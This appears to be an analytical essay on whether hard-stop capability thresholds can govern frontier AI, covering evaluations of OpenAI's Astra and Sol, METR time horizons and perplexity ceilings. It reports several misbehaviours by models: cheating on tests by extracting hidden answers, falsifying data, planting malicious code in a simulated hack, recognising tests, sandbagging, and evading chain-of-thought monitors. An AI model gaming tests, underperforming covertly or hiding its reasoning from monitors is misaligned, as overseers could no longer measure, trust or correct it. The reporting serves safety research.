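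OpenAI also replaced two of its three tests for more advanced biological abilities. One had asked models which of five proteins would bind to a target, without stating that only one would. Some versions of the model in training inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI says it is difficult to set thresholds for the three new tests, so it chose preliminary figures after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. A hard stop tied to one of these figures would be easy to apply, but the threshold would be partly guesswork.

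Even when a test is sound, the verdict can change if the model doesn't show its full ability. One multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge has a threshold of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it refused many of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to avoid dangerous subjects. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. Astra's real ability is probably between those two scores, and because the threshold is too, it's unclear whether Astra reaches it. OpenAI used the higher figure and acknowledges that its evaluations in general give only a lower bound on a model's ability.

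The novices in the biology trial had a similar problem. According to Hong and colleagues, 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models, but the trial can't show how much.

### Three measurements of one model

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model before Astra, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used early submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

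METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Suppose a hard stop had applied at 40 hours, about one working week:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimate (95% range) | Stop if the estimate is 40 hours or more | Stop unless the whole range is below 40 hours |
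|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | No | Yes, just |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Yes | Yes |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Yes | Yes |

The rule could avoid the ambiguity by specifying METR's usual method and its central estimate, in which case OpenAI could have continued. But under that method, a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets a lower score, so a very capable model might stay below the line because it cheats so often. Counting cheating as success could instead overstate a model's ability, by giving it credit for a week's work when it may only have found a bug in the test.

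METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its collection would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. A 40-hour trigger would therefore be well outside the range METR can measure. Five tasks are too few because a model with an even chance of solving each one would solve at least four of them 19 percent of the time, and at most one just as often. METR's estimate also uses shorter tasks, but these provide little information about a model that can do nearly all of them.

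Longer tasks are slow to prepare because somebody has to do each one to find out how long it takes. Timing one person on each of 100 forty-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A team could share the work, but models would keep improving in the meantime. In November 2026, METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

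METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend had led it to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This evidence was probably a better basis for the verdict than any of the three numbers, but weighing it required the kind of judgement that a hard stop is meant to avoid. METR also relied partly on information from OpenAI, Sol's developer, which had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

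### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. It affects an ability test only if the model deliberately does badly. Even a good result on a behaviour test can mislead, since the model may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.

OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 50.6 percent of samples. At a lower setting the figure was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in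 either direction, because of the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

For its own comparison, OpenAI used more realistic material, replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. It found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of Astra's attempts and 2.8 percent of Sol's. Astra received 34 serious flags for misaligned behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. The difference remained when OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, which suggests that some of the improvement is real. However, a model can notice a test without writing this down. OpenAI also relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and less revealing.

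Evaluation awareness could also cause false stops. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in a simulated hacking challenge in which somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by mistake. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra tried to plant malicious code in outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes spotted real errors in the simulation.

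If Astra attacked only because it had correctly identified the environment as simulated, a stop based on this test would be a response to behavior that wouldn't occur in practice. But AISI pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. AISI was still running experiments to settle the question when OpenAI published these results.

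Rodriguez said on her podcast that the testers had told OpenAI "they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe". The testers' published statements were narrower, and neither covered Astra's safety as a whole. Apollo commented on its own tests for deception and sabotage, which covered six simulated environments. AISI made no claim about how well developers could monitor Astra overall, because it had not directly tested whether the model could evade monitors. Rodriguez is right, though, that these tests could not show that Astra was safe, and OpenAI went ahead based on its wider evidence.

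### Checking the model's written reasoning

Testers who suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra and Sol to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects. Both models' scores fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, software that monitored the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. In a similar programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

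Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and it needs to write less. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. It estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that take a person less than 4 minutes. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training.

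These results show what Astra can do when told to hide things, but they aren't evidence that it does so on its own. When OpenAI told Astra only that software was monitoring its reasoning, the model did not conceal its deliberate mistakes any better. In a hacking test, however, the same kind of warning made it write much less reasoning, and none at all in some successful attacks. Software that could also see the model's actions caught all of those attacks.

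Monitoring a model's actions helps much less with sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI's production monitor could see both the answers and the reasoning, but it caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes on the dangerous-subjects test, whichever model made them. Current monitoring is therefore better at catching obvious sabotage than at catching a model that hides its ability on the tests that would trigger a hard stop.

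Newer models may be even harder to test. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), about eleven weeks after the first Astra. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

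In its June report on Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and other bad habits were easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse ones. It said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra misbehaved less in OpenAI's tests and was harder to monitor. OpenAI may have made it better behaved, better at hiding misbehavior, or both. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't rule out the second explanation, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

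### Abilities that testers can confirm quickly

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a computer can check whether an attack worked. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal.

In one test that OpenAI describes, experts asked Astra to break into a web browser and supervised it without giving advice. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra broke into the official release after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. A model can deliberately underperform on a test, but a working attack shows that it has at least that much ability.

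OpenAI still had to decide whether these successes amounted to "many" protected systems. Irregular, an outside security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges but none of the seven hardest, and saw no successful attacks on fully protected targets. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical based on the evidence as a whole.

Evaluations can quickly show that a model has a capability when success is easy to verify. Quickly ruling a capability out is much harder, because testers may not have elicited everything the model can do. For biological weapons, both take a long time.

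### Early-warning tests and safety margins

One way to deal with the delay is to set an early-warning line, like Anthropic's original buffer. Suppose the danger level is a time horizon of 40 hours and the warning comes at 10. All three estimates for Sol are above 10 hours, so nobody would need to settle the argument about cheating before acting. If time horizons doubled every four months, this fourfold margin would give testers eight months, about as long as the biology trial took from its first session to publication.

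The harm from a false alarm depends on what the warning triggers. If it halts development, it could hold back many models that are still well below the danger level. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an 11.3-hour time horizon roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6's and is shorter than Claude Mythos's. A halt at 10 hours would therefore have stopped all three models. If the aim was to prevent fully automated AI research, METR's verdict implies that stopping Sol would have been a mistake. If the warning only requires more testing, a false alarm does much less harm, but the extra tests have to be finished before a model reaches the danger level.

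A margin can also cover future models. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves out of human control. METR could build on that conclusion when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no important changes in how OpenAI had designed or trained it.

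This saves time because testers don't have to start again with each release, but it works only if progress is fairly smooth and the danger level is still far away. A margin that looks large for one model could disappear within a few releases. On METR's usual count, Sol's time horizon was about four times as long as that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although METR had revised its set of tasks in between.

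Once every new model crosses a warning threshold, the threshold no longer helps to tell them apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest, as "High" risks in biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity. If a High rating had led to a halt rather than stronger safeguards, OpenAI could not have sold any of the three.

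### Treating "cannot rule out" as a yes

Another reply is to assume that a model has crossed the line until tests show otherwise, as Anthropic did in its 2025 rule on biological weapons. OpenAI did something similar after Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of the four tests for helping novices. It "precautionarily" treated the model as High in biology, but accepted that later laboratory studies might change this conclusion.

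The number of false stops then depends on how many harmless models the tests can clear. If tests can clear 60 of 90 harmless models, the rule wrongly stops 30. If the tests become less effective and can clear only 20, it wrongly stops 70, even though the models are no more dangerous. Better tests would reduce false stops, but testers would have to keep developing them as fast as models improved.

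Sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, makes the problem worse. Astra scored below the thresholds on all four of the current tests for OpenAI's Critical level in biology, and the company concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Someone applying the rule literally could object that OpenAI has admitted it might not catch a sandbagging model. By that reasoning, a low score from a model like Astra could never rule out a dangerous ability, and the rule would stop every sufficiently capable model, whatever its results.

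Few people would go that far without some sign that the model was sandbagging. thezvi worries about sandbagging on the biology tests for GPT-6.2 Astra but doubts, without much confidence, that the model deserves a Critical rating. As with Anthropic's Level 3 safeguards, this kind of uncertainty is tolerable unless crossing the threshold means a long halt.

### The same evidence under other rules

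Replacing the hard stop with a safety case would not improve the evidence. A safety case claiming that Astra was well aligned would have to cite tests that the model often recognised as tests, and Apollo's warning about them would still apply. A developer could rely more on containment, but that argument is much less useful once it offers the model to the public. With a risk report, somebody would still have to decide whether doubts like METR's about Sol were serious enough to justify stopping.

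A 60-day waiting period would have been twenty times as long as the three days Apollo had with Astra. It would have helped much less with the biology trial, which needed 58 days for the laboratory sessions alone and another six months before publication. Extra time also doesn't prevent a model from recognising a test. Embedded evaluators might help, because they could compare a model's test results with its behaviour in the company's everyday work. They would need the access to internal systems that METR asks for, and OpenAI's first agreements with outside evaluators grant only some of it.

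## Can one line catch capabilities that arrive unevenly?

Even a fast and accurate evaluation measures only the ability it was designed to test. A hard stop tied to the result relies on the model's other dangerous abilities advancing at roughly the same pace. Critics say that capabilities develop unevenly. This unevenness covers several different problems, which affect a trigger in different ways.

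### Three meanings of "uneven"

A model can be strong in one field and weak in another. GPT-6 Astra, for example, reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity but not in biology. A stop based only on biology would not have applied to Astra, while one based only on hacking could halt a model's work on medicine because it can break into a web browser. Testers can avoid this by drawing a line in every field that worries them.

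An ability can also arrive suddenly, so that one model fails a test almost completely and the next one passes. A safety margin like Anthropic's original buffer won't help if the ability first appears when a model reaches the danger level, because earlier tests will find no sign of it, however wide the buffer is.

A fixed rule works worst when a model gains a kind of ability that nobody predicted, because no line exists for it. *Unexpected capabilities*, from the European think tank CFG, compares evaluators to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. When two researchers asked an early version of ChatGPT to repeat the term "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined the word "distribute" instead. The error was harmless, but the developers didn't expect it. CFG also quotes Amodei as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of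 the things it can do.

Rare behaviour is more likely to show up when many people use a model. If some behaviour appears in one conversation out of 100,000, there is about a 99 percent chance that it won't appear in 1,000 test conversations. It would appear about ten times in a million conversations with customers.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden gains before most AI companies had safety policies. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters.

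A year later, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets no credit unless all five are right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, its score goes from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for answers that were nearly right, its arithmetic improved gradually. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

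This is encouraging for anyone designing a trigger, because testers who give partial credit can sometimes see an ability coming. But many kinds of harm depend on completing the whole task. An intruder who completes nine-tenths of an attack may gain nothing, so the danger can arrive suddenly even when the skill grows smoothly. Testers also need to know which task to grade before they can give partial credit.

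### How small gains add up over a long task

The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. If a model completes each step with probability *r*, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *r*ⁿ. A model that is 90 percent reliable per step finishes a 50-step task 0.5 percent of the time, while one that is 99 percent reliable finishes it 61 percent of the time.

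| Chance of failing each step | Completes a 10-step task | Completes a 50-step task |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |

A regulator watching only the 50-step task would see a model go from almost always failing to usually succeeding after its error rate had halved three times and then fallen slightly further. A regulator who also watched the 10-step task would have much more warning, since the weakest model in the table already completes it about a third of the time.

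In real tasks, a model that notices a mistake can go back and try again, which makes it more likely to finish than the formula implies. But a single step beyond the model's ability will block the whole task, however reliable the model is at everything else. When somebody finds a way past that step, the success rate can jump even though average reliability has hardly changed.

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview finished the entire attack in 3 of its 10 runs. A model that averages half the steps could be much more than halfway to being dangerous. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps before its first failure would get each step right about 95.3 percent of the time and should already finish about one run in five. To finish 30 percent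 of runs, it would need to get each step right about 96.3 percent of the time, so the two models would have been very close.

This comparison is rough because the steps in a real attack vary in difficulty and ten runs are too few to measure the completion rate precisely. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Still, the comparison shows that being halfway through the task can be a poor guide to how much time is left. A trigger set at completing the attack would have given no warning before Mythos, while one set at 16 steps would have, if somebody had been willing to halt a model that could complete only half the attack.

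### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

One possible remedy is a measure that rises smoothly. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Over almost the same period (14 months), the best score on Epoch's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent to 97.6 percent. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of the wider FrontierMath collection, and a model may get no credit for solving a problem whose official answer is wrong. But even if errors had made 42 percent of the original marks unattainable, the first score would have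 been less than a tenth of the attainable marks, so most of the increase must have come from better models.

Steady progress can produce a jump like this. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, because models at first solve almost nothing, then improve quickly on problems of similar difficulty, and finally have few left to solve. If Tier 4 scores followed a logistic curve, the two results imply that models went from 10 to 90 percent in about nine months. The index rises more evenly because its benchmarks go through their periods of fast improvement at different times.

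The online comment *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* makes a similar point about forecasts of how well models will predict text. Its author thinks the smooth overall curve averages hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs. Someone can extend that curve with a ruler and still have no idea at what score a model will be able to hack computers.

Suppose a trigger is tied to an index that averages 100 separate abilities. Two abilities arrive every month, each going from nothing to full strength at once, so the index rises by two points a month. Five of the abilities are dangerous, and nobody knows the order in which they will arrive. By the time the index reached 20, there would be about a two-in-three chance that a model already had at least one dangerous ability. To keep that chance below 10 percent, regulators would have to set the limit at 2. They could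 set it higher if they knew that the dangerous abilities tended to come late, but then they would again have to forecast particular abilities.

### OpenAI's perplexity ceiling

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on general limits of this kind, based partly on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text.

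A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To calculate perplexity, testers use text that the model didn't see in training and check how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

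perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity

Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the log-perplexity, is about 0.77; a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. The perplexity is therefore about 2.15, equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

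Pachocki published figures for several generations of OpenAI's models. The perplexities in this table assume that he used natural logarithms, as researchers normally do.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
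| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.7 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

Small differences in log-perplexity add up over a passage, as errors do over a long task. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.7 assigns the correct 50-token continuation about 150 times as much probability as a model at 0.8.

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and that later training and prompting bring out what the model can already do. In his example, reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved math problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks AI research could go the same way, with a sudden surge of basic advances in pretraining as soon as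 2027.

He expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 but says he doesn't know what they will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit. His proposed ceiling would therefore stay in place until developers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to software that reads a model's chain of thought. The milestone is general, like the measure, because developers should at least be able to see what a model is doing if nobody can predict what it will be able to do.

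Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in the company's proposal for a movable limit on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They want this limit even if developers learn to align AI perfectly, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations to define the capability thresholds at which developers must show that their safeguards are sufficient.

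The proposal still lacks several parts of a complete hard stop. Pachocki suggests a measure and an example of a milestone, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that he doesn't specify the actual milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the later post also doesn't give the first limit, choose an inspector or set a penalty. Altman and Brockman accept that applying the standards will take some judgement.

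### A limit set just below GPT-4

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads Pachocki's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5 was the exception because OpenAI had made it larger.

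If governments had adopted a ceiling just below GPT-4's log-perplexity in 2023, on Mowshowitz's reading it would have missed nearly three years of gains. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, and 24 of those points came with GPT-5 or earlier models, while perplexity hardly changed.

The same ceiling would have stopped GPT-4.5, which disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst at Epoch who believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5, which came out about six months later, used less computing power for pretraining. A limit meant to hold back the most capable models would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the reasoning models that overtook it.

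Mowshowitz's reading depends on the graph being accurate. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the graph corrects for this. OpenAI also admits it used only a small amount of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of how it was measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

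In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in models whose weights anyone can download. He compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well, and found that newer ones still scored higher on Epoch's index. Their scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other text.

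If the same percentages applied to the most advanced models, a perplexity ceiling would cut the index's growth from about 14 points a year to about 7, with a range of 5 to 10.5. Capability would grow substantially more slowly, but it would keep growing. Ivanov isn't sure that his result would carry over, especially because a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into everything else.

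To keep total capability constant as later training improved, regulators would have to tighten the limit, making companies build on weaker base models than the ones they already had. But OpenAI expects the limits to loosen as safety techniques get better. A perplexity limit also leaves out what a finished model gains from better tools or more computing time per answer.

Perplexity has tracked progress better recently. Mowshowitz sees a huge improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and OpenAI's models acquired their most worrying hacking abilities during that period. A ceiling set between the two might have taken effect at about the right time. But nobody could have known in 2023 that the measure would stop tracking progress for almost three years and then start again.

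### Comparing one company's score with another's

One weakness on Pachocki's own list, which Mint's *Explained* quotes, is that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because each uses different data for training and testing.

Different tokenizers make the comparison harder. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in four. One treats the word as a single token, so its log-perplexity is 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in two, so its average is 0.69, even though both models predict the word equally well. This matters for a shared limit because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). A naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit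 than they are.

The standard correction for differing tokenizers is to measure bits per byte, as Sebastian Raschka's website on how language models work recommends. This divides the total prediction error by the length of the original text instead of the number of tokens. If the word in the example is five bytes long, both models score 0.4 bits per byte. The models still have to process the same text in the same way, and other companies don't have the internal code that OpenAI used. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and test everyone's base models on it.

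Until that happens, Mowshowitz is content to compare each company's models with its own earlier ones. That would show whether a company was speeding up. It would work less well for setting a ceiling, because a rule allowing every company the same improvement over its last model would preserve the current leader's advantage.

Even with a neutral test, someone would have to decide which model to measure. Pachocki notes that new techniques can blur the boundary between pretraining and later training. A company close to the ceiling could stop pretraining just below it and move some of the remaining learning to a later stage, where the rule didn't apply. Inspectors would notice only if they looked at the whole training process.

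The size of each step is uncertain too. Some text is impossible to predict, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of 0, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible value is 0.6, a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.4, the same drop removes a quarter. Pachocki expects progress on the measure to slow as models approach the lowest possible value, even though smaller improvements will then mean larger leaps in intelligence. Equally spaced limits could therefore allow ever larger jumps in ability between safety checks.

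### What a coarse line can do

The best argument for the ceiling is that it doesn't require anyone to know which ability is coming next. In 2023, a regulator could not have written a good test for solving long-standing problems in mathematics, because models were nowhere near solving them. But a rule that limited general improvement would have covered that ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and is one of the best-known advocates of halting AI development, remarked after seeing OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. This counts against claims that a particular score is safe, but it also suggests that regulators will do badly if they have to list the dangers beforehand.

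Perplexity also remains usable for longer than most benchmarks. Pachocki points out that most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2 or GPT-3, while the tests from their time were largely too easy by the time of GPT-4. Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, without waiting for a laboratory trial, so they could stop at the limit before anyone had turned the base model into a product.

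A limit on prediction also has an advantage over limits on computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called perplexity a natural measure for limits on the pace of AI. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. If a company learns to train an equally good model with half the chips, a limit on computing power becomes looser, while a limit on prediction stays as strict as before.

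A common limit might also affect the leading companies at roughly the same time. Epoch found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, but that no model since has led for much more than three months. If the companies had all agreed to stop at the limit, the first to reach it would probably not have to wait long for its closest rivals.

None of this shows where the line should go. A limit at GPT-4's level would have been far too low for anyone who thinks its successors have been worth having. Pachocki got his window of 0.68 to 0.7 by extrapolating recent progress, and the "transformative" abilities he expects there could be mostly beneficial. A limit just above that window would be a reasonable precaution for someone who worries more about missing a necessary stop than making an unnecessary one, but it would rest on very little evidence about danger.

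### Separate lines for separate fields

The usual alternative is to set a threshold for each dangerous ability, as most company policies do. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, accepts that developers should have to show they can control a model before they train a more powerful one. But he wants them to test whether it completes tasks, respects limits on its access and behaves safely in an isolated environment. He argues that developers can't tell anything from perplexity about what an agent will do with an API key, the credential that lets a program use an online service. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

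Separate thresholds work well for safeguards on models with uneven skills because each safeguard can match the danger in its field. OpenAI could restrict what Astra did in cybersecurity without assuming it was equally dangerous in biology. But a hard stop on training or release applies to the whole model, so crossing the threshold in one field also stops everything the model does safely.

More lines also mean more false alarms. Suppose a policy has six thresholds, and each wrongly halts 10 percent of safe models. If the errors are independent, the policy will halt 47 percent of safe models. Testers could make each threshold harder to cross, but they would miss more dangerous models.

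The main gap is still the ability that nobody thought to include. Mengesha's examples of dangers that fall between categories show that even known risks can be missed. A model might also stay just under the lines for hacking, deception and long-term planning, even though the three together would make it hard to control. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic prefers evaluations of particular capabilities to perplexity, but he complains that the company hasn't named a specific measure to replace perplexity.

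Developers can use both approaches, and OpenAI doesn't propose using perplexity alone. The important choice is how to combine them in a rule. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a set of field tests misses 2 of them and wrongly stops 9 safe models. Suppose developers add a general limit that alone catches 60 percent of dangerous models and halts 20 percent of safe ones, and that the two measures' errors are independent.

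| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Field tests alone | 2 | 9 |
| Stop if either measure exceeds its limit | 0.8 | 25.2 |
| Stop only if both do | 5.2 | 1.8 |

Stopping when either measure exceeds its limit does less harm than relying on the field tests alone only if a missed stop is more than 13.5 times as bad as a false one. Requiring both to exceed their limits would spare most of the safe models but miss more than half of the dangerous ones. The case for stopping on either measure would be weaker if both tended to miss the same models, as they might when later training produces an ability that nobody has thought to test.

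A general limit could instead trigger a broader search for new abilities, with a halt only if the search finds something dangerous or developers can't monitor the model well enough. False alarms would then take up some testing time. But the search could miss the ability that matters, so CFG recommends protections that don't depend on finding it, including legal liability, hardware controls and internationally supervised research facilities.

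## Does the danger lie in the model or in its use?

A perplexity ceiling and field-by-field tests both measure the model itself. If harm depends mainly on who uses a model, with what tools and for what purpose, a hard stop based on an accurate measurement can still halt the wrong thing. Critics who hold this view would move most of the limits from the model to its use.

### The phishing email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file, and an honest colleague could send the same words. The harm is in the file, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop a model from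 writing phishing emails is to make it refuse all requests for emails.

They think biology is similar. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A developer that relies on refusals will therefore help some criminals and turn away many harmless customers. These are the same two errors, missed stops and false stops, applied to single requests instead of whole models.

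Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents. They accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. In his reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe objects to blanket statements on either side. He thinks some protections work best in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that it takes skill to tell which.

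Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much harm a model's release adds to what people can already do, given existing tools and defences, rather than whether the model is dangerous. In 2024 they said that this marginal risk was low for open models that look for software flaws. That answer is now out of date. In April 2026, according to AISI, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, and open models are only months behind. The question is still useful, but answering it requires testing each new generation of models.

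### Gains that come after the test

A model can also become more capable after its evaluation without any change to its basic training. *Position* (Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these improvements "non-model gains" and divides them into three main kinds.

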